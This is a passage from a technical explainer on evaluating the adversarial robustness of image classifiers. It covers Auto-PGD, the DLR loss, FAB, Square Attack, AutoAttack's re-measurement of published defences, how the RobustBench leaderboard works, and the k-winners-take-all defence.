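2. Take an ordinary PGD step to a provisional point, $z^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^k))\big)$.
3. Blend that step with the previous move, which gives the search some momentum: $x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\big)$.
4. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
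5. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step size.
6. After halving it, go back to the recorded best point and continue from there.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each of them, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

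- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At step 22, that means 16 or fewer out of 22.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss on record has not improved since then. This catches a search that goes round in circles, climbing on most steps and losing the gain on the others.

At a budget of 8/255, Auto-PGD's step size starts at 16 brightness levels. If it were halved at every checkpoint, it would end at a sixteenth of a level. On the toy classifier from the first section, the first step reaches the best corner of the box, which took PGD four steps of 2/255. Real classifiers have curved losses, so the later, smaller steps matter for them.

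Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes, on 43 models trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Where it lost, the best attack was usually PGD with a fixed step of $2\varepsilon$, which did badly on most other models. Croce and Hein suspect that the defences in these cases mask their gradients, since PGD with such a large step is close to a random search.

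### A loss that ignores the scale of the outputs

Write $z_i$ for the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities $p_i$. Cross-entropy is

$$\text{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\textstyle\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Adding a constant to every logit does not change it, but multiplying them all by a constant does. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss,

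$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{m - z_y}{a_1 - a_3},$$

where $m$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and $a_1$ and $a_3$ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. It lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and becomes positive when the model is wrong. Suppose a network with three classes gives an image the logits (3, 1, 0), and the first class is correct. Multiplying the logits by 100 has this effect:

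| Logits | Probabilities | Gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | (0.844, 0.114, 0.042) | (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042) | −0.67 |
| (300, 100, 0) | (1, 0, 0) after rounding | (0, 0, 0) | −0.67 |

In the second row, the probabilities of the wrong classes (about $10^{-87}$ and $10^{-130}$) round to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. The DLR loss is $(1-3)/(3-0)$ in the first row and $(100-300)/(300-0)$ in the second. The factor of 100 cancels, so the gradient with respect to the image is the same in both rows.

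The plain score difference, $m - z_y$, also avoids the rounding problem. The previous section used it to fix that problem for the ballot classifiers, which had only two classes, too few for the DLR loss. But it still depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein argue that a defence could in principle mask its gradient by extreme rescaling. In their tests, the score difference did up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss on a single model and never more than 5 points better.

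The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. With cross-entropy loss, the most consistent version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% across the 43 models, and Auto-PGD left 54.0%. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss lowered the average to 48.5%.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the DLR loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\text{Targeted-DLR}(x,y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{a_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(a_3 + a_4)}.$$

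The denominator now includes $a_4$, the fourth-highest logit, because $t$ may be the third-highest class. The original fraction would then be constant at −1, so the attack would have nothing to maximize.

### FAB and Square Attack

AutoAttack includes the other two attacks because they fail in different circumstances from PGD. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The model fails on an image if that change fits within the budget, so a single run gives a result for every budget.

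At each step, FAB treats the network as if it were linear around the current image. With $c$ as the correct class, it estimates the distance to the boundary with each wrong class $l$ as

$$d_l = \frac{|f_l(x) - f_c(x)|}{\|\nabla f_l(x) - \nabla f_c(x)\|_q},$$

where $q$ is 1 for $\ell_\infty$ changes and 2 for $\ell_2$ changes. It picks the nearest boundary and finds two points on it, one closest to the current image and one closest to the original. It then moves to a weighted average of the two, overshooting slightly to get across. If the label changes, FAB records the image, goes a tenth of the way back towards the original, and starts again from there. In this way it follows the boundary towards smaller and smaller changes.

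For the toy classifier, the distance is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, $0.1/4 = 0.025$, or about 6.4/255. This matches the earlier finding that an attack on this image can succeed at 7/255 but not at 6/255. Multiplying the weights and constant by a million, which stopped PGD, leaves the distance at $100{,}000/4{,}000{,}000 = 0.025$. FAB reduced the accuracy of Pang and colleagues' network to 0.3% without any rescaling or choice of step size.

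FAB still needs useful gradients, even though their scale doesn't matter. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) proposed a black-box attack that uses no gradients. It repeatedly makes a random change to the image, checks the class scores, and keeps the change only if it reduces the correct class's score lead over the highest-scoring wrong class.

The search is efficient because of the kind of changes it tries. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and each stripe shifts every colour up or down by the full $\varepsilon$. It then picks a square at a random position and, for each colour, resets the whole square to either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ from the original. Successful $\ell_\infty$ perturbations usually have nearly every value at one of these limits, so the search tries only the limits. The squares suit convolutional networks,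 which scan an image with small square filters. On a CIFAR-10 image, AutoAttack's schedule shrinks the squares from 29 pixels across to 4.

### The standard version

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in a fixed order, and each one receives only the images that survived those before it. An image counts as robust if all four fail. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, counted how many forward and backward passes through the network a surviving image needs:

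| Order | Attack | Runs per image | Length of a run | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 | 100 steps | 200 |
| 2 | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9, one per target class | 100 steps | 1,800 |
| 3 | FAB, targeted | 9, one per target class | 100 steps | 2,727 |
| 4 | Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

The total is 9,727 passes, just over half of them for Square Attack.

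The nine targets are the wrong classes the model scores highest, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with nine targets against Auto-PGD with no target and five random restarts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted attack lowered accuracy more on 35 of 36 models, in one case by 12.5 points. Targets also save computation for FAB, since the untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at every step and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

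AutoAttack has a different version for defences that make random choices. In this version, Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients at each step, which is the EOT technique from the previous section, and Square Attack averages 20 runs of the model before it accepts a change. This version omits FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can undo them. Cross-entropy does slightly better than DLR against these defences because maximizing it lowers the model's confidence in the correct class, which makes the error more likely to survive the next random draw.

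According to the software's README, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, the developers added automatic checks in September 2021 for models on which the standard version may be inadequate. One check warns the user when Square Attack does better than the gradient-based attacks.

### Re-measuring more than fifty published models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. For 48 of the 49 models without randomness, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. The median drop was about 3.9 percentage points. Thirteen scores fell by more than 10 points, and eight of those fell by more than 30.

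The table gives some of the results in per cent, with each attack run separately on the whole test set. All the models are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 except the last, which is for MNIST at 0.3. Carmon and colleagues and Qin and colleagues used variants of adversarial training, and Feature Scatter is another variant. Chan and colleagues regularized the network's gradients, and Taghanaki and colleagues added a layer meant to map images onto more separable features.

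| Model | Claimed | Auto-PGD, CE | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Qin and colleagues | 52.81 | 55.70 | 52.85 | 53.28 | 60.01 | 52.84 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Feature Scatter | 60.6 | 64.42 | 37.29 | 38.48 | 59.12 | 36.64 |
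| Pang and colleagues | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Chan and colleagues | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Taghanaki and colleagues | 64.25 | 30.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The one exception is the model of Qin and colleagues, whose published score was 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's. They had attacked it with a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 gradient steps per image, whereas AutoAttack needs at most 1,900 backward passes.

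Each of the four attacks, used alone, would have given some model a score that was far too high. Cross-entropy left 89% accuracy on Pang and colleagues' network, which has no robustness, and Square Attack left 71% on Chan and colleagues'. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable. On its worst model, it left accuracy 12 points higher than the best of the other attacks did. The largest such gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for cross-entropy. The attacks also succeed on different images. For one model by Wang and Zhang, no single attack reduced accuracy below 31.2%, but the four together reduced it to 29.4%.

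The results were different for the nine MNIST models. Square Attack did better than both versions of Auto-PGD on nearly all of them, including the model trained by Mądry and colleagues, where it reduced accuracy to 88.6%, compared with 90.6% for Auto-PGD. By the checklist's test, this suggests gradient masking, so even adversarially trained models may have this problem on MNIST. The most robust MNIST model came from certified training. Its designers had proved that its accuracy under attack is at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 93.96%, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.64 points.

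Croce and Hein also tested six randomized models, three of them at two budgets. All nine scores were lower than those in the original papers, seven of them by more than 10 points. The score of one model, a classifier treated as an energy-based model, fell from 47.6% to 9.9% at a budget of 8/255.

These results changed the ranking of defences. Feature Scatter's claimed 60.6% had placed it far ahead of Mądry and colleagues' model, but it fell more than 7 points behind under AutoAttack. The defences that still ranked highest were all variations of adversarial training, and the leading ones on CIFAR-10 trained on extra data. The results leave out some defences whose designers did not answer or could not supply a model or code, and their robustness to AutoAttack is unknown.

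Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, which bases its ranking on AutoAttack's scores.

### How much of AutoAttack is necessary

Most of AutoAttack's running time on adversarially trained models is spent on attacks that rarely succeed on images the earlier attacks missed. *Less is More* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For a network trained on extra images from a diffusion model, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy succeeded on 28.6% of the images, and adding the targeted DLR attack raised that to 32.2%. Adding FAB and Square Attack did not increase the success rate further, but raised the average number of passes per image from 1,440 to 6,683. On two other adversarially trained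 networks, the same two attacks together added at most 0.2 percentage points.

The results were different for a fourth network, whose defence relied on obfuscated gradients. Auto-PGD succeeded on 75.6% of the images, FAB added no further successes, and Square Attack raised the success rate to 86.5%. Melis and colleagues conclude that the full set of attacks isn't worth running on models without gradient masking. But an evaluator often doesn't know whether a new model masks its gradients, and Square Attack is the part of AutoAttack most likely to reveal it.

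Some researchers shorten the test anyway. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts Auto-PGD from 100 steps to 40. Its scores are about half a point higher than RobustBench's for the same models. This is fine when every model in a comparison gets the same shortened test, but half a point can change a model's rank on a leaderboard.

### Attacks that go slightly lower or run faster

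Several attacks have since improved on AutoAttack, mainly by choosing better targets or better starting points. MultiTargeted, by Gowal and colleagues, is an older attack that also works through target classes. It is a version of PGD that aims at a new wrong class on each restart. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran it with only three targets and 500 steps per image. Three adversarially trained models kept between 0.5 and 0.9 points more accuracy than under AutoAttack. On Feature Scatter the gap was 14 points, so an attack with few targets is a poor substitute for the full AutoAttack when the gradients are unreliable.

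Liu and colleagues' own attack, Adaptive AutoAttack, uses earlier results to choose its starting points. Before each run of PGD, it picks a random direction in the space of class scores, such as "lower cat, raise truck", and moves the image a few steps that way. After the first round, it favours directions similar to those that led to adversarial examples. For most models, these directions lower the correct class's score. For a few, they raise it, which Liu and colleagues take as a possible sign of gradient masking. The attack also drops the most resistant images, a further tenth of them at each restart, and uses the saved steps on the rest.

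Adaptive AutoAttack lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack on all 47 models tested, but only by 0.1 points on average. The largest difference was 0.46 points, on a model that AutoAttack had already reduced to 1.35% accuracy. The greater benefit is speed, as Adaptive AutoAttack needed about a tenth of the forward passes and a fifth of the backward passes. The reduction was much smaller for Feature Scatter, with 2.7 times fewer forward passes and 1.5 times fewer backward passes.

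MALT, the attack of Melamed and colleagues, changes only the choice of targets. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, but a class with a high score doesn't always have a close boundary. Suppose the correct class leads class A by 2 and class B by 3, and a unit change to the image can close the gap to A by 1 and the gap to B by 3. Then A is 2 units away and B only 1, even though A has the higher score. MALT estimates this distance, the gap divided by the rate at which it can be closed, for the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes. It then attacks the nine closest, using Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. FAB uses the same ratio, but MALT computes it only once, at the original image. Melamed and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers, the class with the smallest ratio needs the smallest $\ell_2$ change. Real networks are close enough to linear over such short distances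 that the ranking remains useful.

On four CIFAR-100 models and five ImageNet models from RobustBench, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did and on a few more, including one whose successful target class ranked 52nd by score. Robust accuracy was 0 to 0.07 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack. For the best ImageNet model, it fell from 59.90% to 59.84%, or three images out of 5,000. MALT ran about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet and three and a half times faster on CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10 models, it has less room for improvement because AutoAttack already targets all nine wrong classes. MALT also drops FAB and Square Attack, and all nine models came from the top of RobustBench, so these results are little evidence of how well it would handle gradient masking.

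The broadest recent claim against AutoAttack comes second-hand from Talluri (2026), who reports in the survey *AUTO-ART* that an attack called Margin Decomposition beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Margin Decomposition is meant for models in which one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the rest and misdirects the search. Talluri does not say how large the gains were. Talluri also states that AutoAttack found errors of more than 10 points in most published scores, but the actual count was 13 of 49, so the survey's figures need checking against the original papers.

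### Where a fixed attack falls short

Gains of a tenth of a point suggest that AutoAttack comes close to the best that known attacks can do against adversarially trained models. It can fall much further short against other kinds of defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, but they needed a different attack for each and concluded that designing such attacks cannot be automated.

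In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues tried to automate part of the work of designing adaptive attacks. Their tool, also called Adaptive AutoAttack, searches through combinations of known attacks, losses and changes to the network, such as removing a layer or applying BPDA. For five leading RobustBench models, all adversarially trained, its results ranged from 0.08 points below AutoAttack's to 0.02 above. The attacks it found ran 1.5 to 3.6 times faster than AutoAttack, but finding them took another 9 to 13 hours per model, so the whole procedure was slower.

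On ten of the 24 models in the study, however, the search lowered accuracy by at least 3 points more than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack left the input-transformation defence from ICLR 2018 with 22.3% accuracy at 4/255, and the search left it with 12.1%. Yao and colleagues had strengthened AutoAttack for the comparison by adding BPDA for defences with non-differentiable parts, where its gradient-based attacks would otherwise have failed. The largest gap was on a classifier with a built-in detector that rejects low-confidence images. AutoAttack left it with 77.6% accuracy, while a sequence of eight attacks chosen by the search left it with 26.9%, lower than the defence's designers had achieved with an attack made for it.

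## RobustBench: how the leaderboard is produced

AutoAttack gave researchers a common test, but its scores are easy to compare only if someone runs it on many models and publishes the results in one place. Croce and Hein first did this with a list on AutoAttack's code page. In 2020, they and six colleagues replaced that list with RobustBench. According to RobustBench's home page, nobody actively maintains the older list any more.

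### Earlier comparisons

Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench with the weaknesses of several earlier public comparisons of defences in mind. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted contests in 2017 and 2018 to find the models that best withstood particular attacks. Both contests had a deadline, so their results covered only the best defences at the time.

DEEPSEC, a benchmark by Ling and co-authors, ran many attacks against many defences. In a 2019 critique, Carlini objected that it reported each defence's average accuracy over several attacks, although a real attacker would use the best one. A defence that keeps 90% accuracy under four attacks and 0% under a fifth averages 72% but has no robustness. Carlini also objected that DEEPSEC tested defences under threat models their designers had not trained them for, and that its perturbations were far too large. Errors on heavily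 altered images mean little, because the changes may have altered the correct label.

The website RobustML lists designers' claims about their defences next to outside evaluations, but has no standard attack. It relies entirely on volunteers to attack the defences, and too few did so to keep it up to date. When a claim had no outside evaluation, readers could not tell whether the defence was strong or nobody had tried to break it.

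Another leaderboard, by Chen and Gu, ranked models by their accuracy under the same weak attack, RayS, which is black-box and uses only the predicted label. The accuracies it reported tended to be even higher than those in the original papers.

RobustBench combines the two approaches. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on the models they list, so evaluating an entry doesn't depend on volunteers. They also accept adaptive attacks from outsiders, which they hope will discourage designers from fitting their defences to AutoAttack, a risk whenever one fixed test decides the ranking.

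### Datasets, budgets and test images

RobustBench has four leaderboards for adversarial attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 robust models on them in July 2026:

| Leaderboard | Budget | Test images | Entries in 2021 | Robust models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 10,000 | 63 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 0.5 | 10,000 | 18 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 10,000 | 14 | 38 |
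| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 4/255 | 5,000 | 6 | 30 |

Croce and colleagues took the budgets from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same. RobustBench also has leaderboards for common corruptions, such as fog, which involve no attacker. On these, the score is the average accuracy on images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.

The maintainers made two compromises for ImageNet. Its usual test set has 50,000 images, too many for an attack that takes a lot of compute, so they drew 5,000 at random and published the list. Models also resize and crop the photographs differently, so the attacker has more input values to change for some models than for others. The maintainers treat resolution as a design choice, like the architecture. The $\ell_\infty$ limit applies to each value separately, so they can use 4/255 for every model.

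### Three conditions on a model

A fixed attack can fail badly on an unusual defence, so Croce and colleagues accept only models that meet three conditions.

**A classifier must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the image.** Without useful gradients, AutoAttack has to rely on Square Attack, a black-box attack, and black-box attacks are usually weaker than gradient-based ones. BPDA can help, but the attacker has to choose a differentiable approximation for each defence, so the test is no longer standardised. This condition excludes thermometer encoding and other defences that round their inputs to a few levels. Croce and colleagues knew of no competitively robust defence that relied only on zero gradients.

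**The model must give the same output every time for the same image.** EOT often works against random defences, but Tramèr and colleagues had found cases where it was not enough. A random model may also classify an image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so robust accuracy would need a different definition for such models. Random resizing and stochastic activation pruning fail this condition. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, also fails it, even though it can have a mathematical guarantee of robustness.

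**The model must not run an optimization loop when it classifies an image.** Gradients through such a loop are hard to compute, so attackers usually have to design a loss by hand for each defence. This condition excludes Defense-GAN and newer defences that adapt to each image at test time.

These rules would have excluded many of the ICLR 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, but not adversarial training, which held up. However, a defence that cannot appear on the main leaderboard attracts less interest. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that this could bias research, but they considered reliable scores more important than openness. They promised to relax the rules once someone found a reliable standard test for the excluded defences. In May 2026, the README, the project's main documentation, still listed all three rules.

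RobustBench accepts models with certificates if they meet its conditions. One such model, a small network with only 44.73% clean accuracy, keeps 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its designers proved a lower bound of 32.24%. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between these two figures, which are 0.4 points apart.

Meeting the conditions does not guarantee a correct score. For three designs on the leaderboard (k-winners-take-all, a neural ODE and MeanSparse), other attacks later lowered AutoAttack's robust accuracy figure by 2 to 11 points.

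### From submission to listing

Suppose a research group has trained a new CIFAR-10 model and wants it listed. Croce and colleagues describe the procedure in the README.

1. The group publishes a paper on its method. A preprint is enough.
2. It runs RobustBench's evaluation program on all 10,000 test images. The program measures clean accuracy, runs AutoAttack and writes both results to a small record file. The group fills in the rest by hand, including the architecture, any extra training data and the robust accuracy reported in its paper.
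3. It opens an issue, a public request in the project's code repository, using a template for new models. It also shares the checkpoint, which is the file of trained weights.
4. The maintainers run the evaluation themselves to see whether they can reproduce the score.
5. They add the model to the leaderboard and, with the group's permission, to the Model Zoo, a public collection of models that anyone can load with a line or two of code.

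A group that wants to keep its weights private can email them to the maintainers, and the model then appears only on the leaderboard. A group that has run AutoAttack itself can also get a temporary listing without sending its weights. The maintainers mark the score as "unverified" and may remove it if the group never sends the weights.

The README's example record is for a model by Rice, Wong and Kolter, from a 2020 paper on overfitting in adversarial training. It lists a reported robust accuracy of 58% and a measured one of 53.42%. On 10,000 images, the gap is about 460 images that the model appeared to classify robustly but did not. The public leaderboard shows only the measured figure, so readers have to look in the record to see how much a paper overestimated its model's robustness.

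The Model Zoo lets outsiders attack the same weights that the maintainers tested. Before it existed, researchers usually tried new $\ell_\infty$ attacks on just two public models per dataset, one by Mądry and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues. The best attack on the Mądry CIFAR-10 model was only 0.03 points ahead of the second best, and Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had overfitted to these two models. The Zoo has not solved the problem completely. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues still complain in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) of tests that use mismatched models, unverified code and unequal amounts of computation. In 2026 the Zoo held 75 of the 98 robust models on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, so outsiders who want to check the other 23 must get the weights elsewhere.

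### What the columns mean

In April 2026 the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench included these entries, with accuracies in per cent:

| Rank | Model | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack robust accuracy | Best known robust accuracy | AutoAttack potentially unreliable | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 | no | no |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 | no | yes |
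| 16 | Neural ODE | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 | yes | yes |
| 65 | Rice, Wong and Kolter | 85.34 | 53.42 | 53.42 | no | no |
| 79 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 | unknown | no |
| 94 | k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 18.50 | 7.40 | yes | no |
| 99 | Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78 | 0.0 | 0.0 | unknown | no |

"Standard accuracy" is clean accuracy. Two other columns list the architecture and venue, and notes under the paper's title describe anything unusual about the model or its evaluation.

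RobustBench ranks models by their best known robust accuracy, the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation the maintainers have accepted. This is the tightest available upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. Bunzel used the AutoAttack column instead and named MeanSparse models the most robust on all four leaderboards, but by best known robust accuracy they come second on three and third on ImageNet.

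The "potentially unreliable" column records whether AutoAttack issued a warning during the evaluation. Of the 98 robust models, two have the warning and 65 do not. The other 31 are marked "unknown". They all date from 2021 or earlier, so the maintainers probably tested them before the warning existed.

The "extra data" label is applied inconsistently. The top-ranked model trained on 300 million synthetic images and is listed as using no extra data. The second-ranked model is the same network with one operation added, but it is listed as using some. The notes are more informative because they usually give the number of synthetic images. According to the notes, seven entries also use a budget of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, which makes their test very slightly easier.

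The table has no column for how much each defence reduces clean accuracy, and the only undefended network to compare against is in the last row. Bunzel compared each model with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar architecture. On the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images. More than half of the comparisons used a similar rather than identical architecture, but the gap was about the same, 7.9 points, for the 41 exact matches.

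### Filing a lower score

Anyone who finds an attack that beats AutoAttack on a listed model can open an issue in the repository, using a template for external evaluations. If the maintainers accept the result, they put the lower figure in the "best known" column and add a note on the attack that produced it. The model may then drop in the ranking, although its AutoAttack score stays visible. The maintainers also run adaptive attacks when AutoAttack issues a warning. If a new attack with no settings to tune consistently beat AutoAttack with similar compute, they would make it the standard test.

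Outsiders have rarely changed a score. In April 2026, the best known score was lower than the AutoAttack score for 16 of the 98 models; the scores of the other 82 came from AutoAttack alone. For 12 of the 16, the lower score came from the original evaluation by the model's designers. Eleven of those 12 evaluations combined AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, which lowered the score by at most 0.13 points. Only four models had a lower score from someone else's evaluation: the two MeanSparse models, the neural ODE and k-winners-take-all.

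The "best known" figures also don't cover every published result. The attack by Liu and colleagues lowered one model's accuracy by 0.46 percentage points from the 1.35% measured by AutoAttack. The leaderboard has one model at 1.35%, and both of its columns still show that figure. A difference this small hardly matters to anyone choosing a defence, but it shows that the leaderboard includes a lower score only after someone submits it. RobustML depended on volunteers for all its evaluations, and RobustBench still depends on them for nearly everything beyond AutoAttack.

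### Random seeds, running time and software

AutoAttack makes random choices, so two runs can give different results. Croce and colleagues ran the full test with four random seeds on one model from each leaderboard, using a single V100 graphics processor:

| Leaderboard and architecture | Robust accuracy (mean) | Standard deviation | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, WideResNet-28-10 | 62.82% | 0.016 points | 11.8 hours |
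| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$, WideResNet-28-10 | 78.80% | 0.000 points | 15.1 hours |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$, WideResNet-34-10 | 28.84% | 0.018 points | 6.6 hours |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, ResNet-18 | 25.31% | 0.010 points | 1.6 hours |

On 10,000 images, 0.016 percentage points is fewer than two images. The running time depends on the network's size and robustness, since AutoAttack stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds.

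The choice of test images matters far more than the seed. If we treat the 10,000 images as a random sample of similar photographs, the standard error of a score of 73.71% is $\sqrt{0.7371 \times 0.2629 / 10{,}000}$, or about 0.44 points. The difference between two models' scores on the same images usually has a smaller standard error, because the models tend to fail on many of the same ones. Still, the models ranked 21st to 23rd are only 0.07 points apart, or seven images. Their order would probably stay the same if AutoAttack were run again, but it could easily change with a new set of photographs.

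Software can also change a score. On ImageNet, different versions of PyTorch and torchvision, the libraries that run the models and prepare the images, changed the same model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points, probably because they resize images slightly differently. In response, Croce and colleagues fixed the version of each library. By 2025, however, the repository's requirements file fixed the version of AutoAttack but set only minimum versions for PyTorch and torchvision. A mistake in image preparation had a larger effect on the ImageNet corruption leaderboard, where the evaluation was resizing and cropping images that were already the right size. When the maintainers corrected this in May 2022, the top two models changed places.

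### What a shortened test does to a score

A full evaluation can take most of a day, so researchers with little hardware cut it down. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, not only shortened AutoAttack but also used just a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images. It attributes the half-point rise in its scores to borderline images that escape the shorter attack. Its published figures are less regular than that:

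| Leaderboard and model's rank | RobustBench | Shortened test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1st | 73.71% | 74.1% | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 5th | 70.69% | 71.3% | +0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 9th | 67.73% | 67.7% | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 43rd | 57.61% | 58.0% | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 1st | 42.66% | 42.7% | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 4th | 39.18% | 38.6% | −0.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 17th | 31.91% | 31.5% | −0.4 |

A weaker attack can hardly produce a lower score on the same images, so the negative differences must come mainly from the choice of images. Picking 2,500 of the 10,000 images at random typically moves a score of 74% by about three quarters of a point in either direction, which is more than the effect the paper attributes to the shorter attack. For ImageNet, the paper drew its own 5,000 images, and three of its four models scored about 1.4 points lower than on RobustBench.

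The paper's scores therefore can't be compared with the leaderboard's. For example, the paper reports that adding a new kind of classifier to the top-ranked model improves its score from 74.1% to 76.4%. The 76.4% is comparable to the paper's own 74.1%, but not to RobustBench's 73.71%.

The README's tutorial has a more extreme example. It loads a model by Carmon and colleagues, which has 59.53% robust accuracy on the leaderboard, and attacks it on 50 images with two of AutoAttack's four attacks. This weaker test gives a lower score, 52%, because each image accounts for two percentage points.

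### Maintenance in 2026

Croce and colleagues opened the code repository in June 2020, and new models arrived steadily for four years but have since stopped. In July 2026 Bunzel found no model from later than 2024 on any of the four leaderboards. In May 2026 the newest item under "News" in the README was four years old.

The project still had some activity in August 2025. Its code had last changed about five months earlier, and over the previous year people had opened seven issues, which took two months on average to close. It isn't clear whether the lists stopped growing because researchers submitted fewer models or because the maintainers processed fewer of them. Money is unlikely to be the reason. When the project began, storing the models cost two dollars a month, the website was free, and the maintainers ran the evaluations on their own university hardware. But each new model needs hours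 of computation and someone to check the result.

Researchers still use the rankings as a reference, and the listed scores remain valid upper bounds on those models' robustness. But the top model on RobustBench in 2026 ranks first only among models submitted up to 2024. A newer model may be more robust, and a newer attack may have lowered a listed model's score without anyone reporting the result to RobustBench.

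## k-winners-take-all: a score that fell from 52% to 7%

One of the two models with a warning on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard uses a defence called k-winners-take-all (k-WTA). Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy, AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and a longer attack reduced it to 7.40%. The model meets all three of the leaderboard's conditions, but its AutoAttack score was still too high, and the warning exists because of this case.

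### An activation that makes the output jump

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) set out to destroy their network's gradients, whereas many other defences have masked theirs by accident. They thought that accurate classifiers would always have adversarial examples, so they looked for a network whose adversarial examples would be "evasive rather than eliminated".

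They changed one component. Most networks pass each layer's values through ReLUs, which keep every positive value. k-WTA ranks all the values in the layer, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The designer chooses $k$ as a fixed share of the layer's values. Xiao and colleagues got their best results with a share of about 10%, and both clean and robust accuracy dropped sharply below that.

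Suppose a layer has four values, $k$ is 2, and the next layer computes the score for "cat" with the weights $(1, 2, -3, 1)$. A tiny change to the image moves two of the four values slightly:

| | Values in the layer | Score with ReLU | Values k-WTA keeps | Score with k-WTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0.90, 0.51, 0.50, 0.20) | 0.62 | (0.90, 0.51, 0, 0) | 1.92 |
| After | (0.90, 0.50, 0.52, 0.20) | 0.54 | (0.90, 0, 0.52, 0) | −0.66 |

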